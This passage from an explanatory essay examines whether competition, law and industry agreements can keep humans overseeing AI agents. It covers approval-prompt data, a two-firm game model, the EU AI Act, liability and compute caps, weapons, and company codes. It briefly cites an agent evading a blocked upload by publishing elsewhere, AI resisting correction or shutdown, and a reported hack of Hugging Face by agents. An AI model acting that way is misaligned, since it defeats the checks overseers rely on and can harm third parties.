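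Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Competition can therefore weaken outside oversight even at a company that invites it. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could also widen the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents produce more work to check, while researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. Automation could narrow the gap if researchers spent the time they saved on oversight, but they could just as easily spend it making models more capable.

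### Rivalry, convenience or justified trust

People may hand over more decisions because their firm would otherwise fall behind competitors, because approving each action is tedious, or because the agent has proved reliable. Any of these would produce the rise in automatic approval that Anthropic recorded, but each should lead to different behavior in other situations.

| Situation | If rivalry is the cause | If convenience is the cause | If justified trust is the cause |
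|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor drops a check | Firms soon drop theirs too | Little changes | Little changes without new evidence that the agent is reliable |
| Someone uses an agent for a hobby | They keep more checks than a firm would | They drop checks as readily as a firm would | They drop checks where mistakes are rare or easy to undo |
| An agent causes serious damage | Firms are reluctant to restore checks alone | Checks return, then lapse again | Checks return until the agent improves |

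Convenience probably explains much of what individual users do. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of approval prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely. The longest turns in Anthropic's data grew steadily from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, without jumping when a new model came out. This suggests users' habits were changing as well as the agent's ability. Jellyfish Research did see the longest turns jump to more than 150 minutes when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, before settling at around 90. Users may have been finding out what the new model could do.

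Some evidence also suggests that trust in AI can be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In a separate Anthropic report, engineers described giving AI work that was easy to verify and keeping high-level design for themselves. But fewer interventions are good evidence of reliability only if people would have noticed the failures, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

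The effect of rivalry between AI companies is harder to isolate because companies can compete on convenience. A programmer tired of one company's approval prompts can switch to another company's agent, so AI companies have a reason to remove prompts even if their customers face no competition. OpenAI introduced automated review four months before Anthropic changed its default. Rivalry could explain this, but a simpler possibility is that both companies were responding to the same complaints.

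The evidence for rivalry is strongest in AI research. Anthropic writes that slowing down would probably be good if it gave society more time to prepare, but could leave everyone less safe if less cautious developers caught up. This is direct testimony that competition affects how fast a leading company is willing to go, although a company that wanted to go fast anyway would also have reason to say it.

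Because auto mode was introduced in stages, researchers could compare business customers whose default changed in August with similar customers that still had to opt in. This would largely avoid self-selection among adopters. If most people kept whichever setting they were given, convenience would be the most likely explanation. Competition would be more likely if firms with close rivals turned approvals off much sooner than public bodies doing similar work. Trust would be more likely if both groups kept approvals for the tasks on which the agent made the most serious mistakes.

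## Can law and agreements keep people in control?

Competition can push firms to drop human checks that all of them would rather keep. A law or an agreement could prevent this, but only if each firm believes its rivals will comply.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether to keep people in the loop. The table shows their profits, with firm A's first.

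| | Firm B keeps people | Firm B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps people | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Firm A drops them | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people, A earns 5 by dropping them and 3 by keeping them. If B drops them, A earns 2 by dropping them too and 1 by keeping them. A therefore earns more by dropping people whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both firms end up with 2, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

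Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any firm that drops people. Dropping them then earns a firm 2 instead of 5 if its rival keeps people, and −1 instead of 2 if the rival drops them too. Keeping people is now the better choice in both cases.

This assumes that the regulator always catches the offender. If it imposes the fine with probability *q*, a firm that drops people while its rival keeps them can expect to earn 5 − 3*q*. This is less than 3 only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If *q* is between one-third and two-thirds, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one firm might keep people and earn 1 while the other breaks the rule and profits. A larger fine can make up for weaker enforcement, as long as the fine multiplied by *q* exceeds 2. A fine of 10 would work if the regulator imposed it just over a fifth of the time.

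Two firms that compete for years might keep people in control without a regulator. Suppose each firm keeps people in control until the other stops, and then stops for good. The firm that stops first gains 2 points once but loses 1 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it expects at least two more rounds. This only works if each firm can see what the other is doing, and if getting ahead once isn't so valuable that later rounds stop mattering.

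The game also assumes that both firms do better when both keep people. If each firm earned 4 when both dropped them, neither would want a rule, and the people whom the firms' mistakes might harm would have to demand one.

### When the first to finish wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which getting ahead once is all that matters. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

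Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means capability matters much more than cutting corners. The teams also share a level of enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*. The gain from winning instead of a rival is *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. These effects balance when:

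*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
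| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case in the table, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes fewer precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But inspectors who check an agreement to limit capability may reveal how close the race is. They could reveal less by checking precautions instead, such as whether a person approves certain actions. The model has no regulators, and its teams choose only once, so its percentages aren't forecasts. It is most relevant to AI research, where a lead might be decisive, and much less relevant to a firm choosing how to run its customer service.

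### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to override the system or stop it safely, with a button or a similar control. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

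Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest or deportation.

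These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm says many of the technical standards companies need are unfinished. That is a fair reason for delay, but by 2028 some companies may have reorganised their work around agents, and bringing people back will then cost more.

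Providers that breach their duties for high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS. Suppose a large company could save 1% of its turnover each year by ignoring the oversight rules. Even if every fine were the full 3%, the company would profit on average if its chance of being fined each year were below one in three.

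A regulator can easily check that a system has a stop button, just as it can check a surgical robot before approving it for sale. It is much harder to check that the overseer is paying attention, and overseers can miss serious risks, as when most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would be stronger if it required companies to plant errors in the system's output and report how many their overseers caught.

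The Act also misses some of the places where pressure to remove people is greatest. A coding agent at a video game company wouldn't normally count as high-risk, and the Act exempts military AI.

### Liability and limits on computing power

Aguirre proposes making autonomy more expensive for developers instead of requiring a person to be involved in each decision. Under his plan, a company that builds or runs an AI combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm the AI caused even if the company wasn't careless. Liability would also be "joint and several", meaning all the responsible companies would be liable and would have to divide the payment among themselves.

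Developers could move from strict liability back to ordinary liability, which usually depends on fault, by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. Aguirre calls an AI passive if it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. The exemption would reward companies for building tools. If an agent had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, strict liability would add an expected $10 million to its annual cost. A passive version could avoid most of that cost, and nobody would have to inspect every office to check that people were still approving actions.

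The modification test is hard to pass, however, because a few lines of code can turn a language model into an agent. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, although AutoGPT ran it as an agent in 2023. He may have meant that GPT-4 was bad at long tasks. A newer model trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning would probably fail the test, even if its developer sold it only as a chatbot.

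Liability also can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. So Aguirre would make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges halt dangerous projects. He accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent the largest risks, and wants governments to license powerful systems before developers train them.

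As a backstop, he would cap the total computing that goes into an AI at 10²⁷ operations and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimates that this speed is roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would take about 116 days to reach the total cap. The speed limit would restrict how far an AI could outpace the people watching it, though neither cap requires a person to approve anything.

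Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Each chip could contain a secret key and stop working unless a remote "governor" regularly renewed its permission. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres away.

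His plan starts with the United States asking companies to pause the largest training runs. The US government would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chipmaking countries, and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee it. The agreement would address the fear that a country that pauses will fall behind, but it depends on whether the rivals with the most to lose agree to inspection.

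Aguirre admits that the caps would become less useful as chips and algorithms improved. He cites a study that found the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computing needed for the most capable systems fell as quickly, developers could do with 10²⁷ operations after three years what had once taken about 16 times as many. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies and cause another political fight.

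### Weapons and nuclear launches

Armies have more to gain than most companies from removing human operators, and no regulator can reliably fine them. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, but the talks require consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a nonbinding resolution that called for more consultations on these weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

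The laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, still apply to an attack by an autonomous weapon. National policies can go further. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so a commander could exercise judgement by choosing where and when to release a weapon.

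A stricter rule would be hard to enforce. A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio signal can look just like one that a pilot steered, and the wreckage may not show which it was. In the two-firm game, a firm would get a large reward for removing human control and face a small chance of a penalty.

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement provides for inspections.

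These promises may last anyway, because a country has good reason to keep this check even if its rival doesn't. Launch decisions are rare, so automating them would save little labour, and launching on a false alarm could destroy the country that did it. The incentive could change if leaders feared an attack so fast that nobody would be left to respond. A promise about the final decision also offers little protection if the leader has only a few minutes and relies on an AI's account of what is happening. The 2022 commitment is better here because it covers the information that leads to the decision.

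### What AI companies have offered

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. An agent that got around a blocked upload by publishing the file elsewhere would therefore have failed, even if the file reached the right people. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the code to train future models.

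Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft had already said it would put human control before maximum capability. The code turns that promise into rules that testers could check. But Microsoft can rewrite the code, and no outsider can penalise the company for doing so. If customers come to prefer agents that find a way around every obstacle, Microsoft will lose business by keeping the code. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the leading companies should coordinate. He called the July hack of Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents a "warning shot".

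In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for coordinated limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

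Any shared limit needs a measurement that rivals accept. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors score lower. The measure is precise, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The proposed limit would restrict how far AI gets ahead of its supervisors, but a company could stay within it while removing every human check from its products.

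Agreements between rivals also carry a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

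The lawsuit may fail, since supporting a policy in public is different from making a secret deal. But courts would be suspicious of an agreement to keep people in the loop, because it can raise profits as a price-fixing cartel does. In the two-firm game, it raises both firms' profits from 2 to 3. A judge would have to decide whether customers were getting a safer product or just a slower and more expensive one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that applied to every company would avoid much of the problem, because rivals wouldn't need their own agreement.

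### Jobs that rules have protected

Airlines show that a legal requirement for human operators can survive decades of competition and automation. US airline flights must have at least two pilots, although software does much of the flying. One pilot can check the other's work and take over if the other falls ill. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to count the pilots, so an airline can't secretly break it to undercut its rivals. The rule is also fairly cheap to follow. If a second pilot cost $300 an hour on a plane with 150 passengers, each passenger would pay $2 an hour.

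Regulators have allowed smaller crews when they thought the evidence justified it. Many airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, but new designs in the 1980s didn't need one. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. It concluded that airlines couldn't yet show this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty in current cockpits. Pilots' unions have their own interest in keeping the second pilot's job, but there is also a safety argument for it that regulators can test.

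The case for keeping New York's subway conductors, whom Schulman mentioned as a warning about his "leash", is weaker. Early trains needed several workers to operate doors and gates by hand. Later controls let one conductor open every door, and many other metro systems now leave this to the driver or run trains with no staff on board. Most New York trains still have both a driver and a conductor. Conductors also watch the platform and help in evacuations, as their supporters say, but other cities use cameras and station staff for this. The transport workers' union has protected the job through its contracts and political influence.

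A public transport system can keep such a job for a long time because passengers can't easily switch to a rival subway. A law could avoid the same result with AI by requiring companies to compare supervised and unsupervised systems every few years and keep the person only where supervision prevented harm. An independent body would need to run the tests, because companies would benefit from finding that people were unnecessary.

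### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human operator can also protect the company more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nominally in charge of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame, even if the operator had little real control.

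A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, wasn't watching the road, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its safety drivers paid attention. The car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

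Approval prompts could shift blame in the same way. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, its developer can point out that an employee clicked "yes", even if the employee had 200 requests to answer that day and couldn't have understood this one. The developer would then have little reason to make the prompts clearer or less frequent. Joint and several liability would weaken this defence, because the hospital could still claim damages from the developer.
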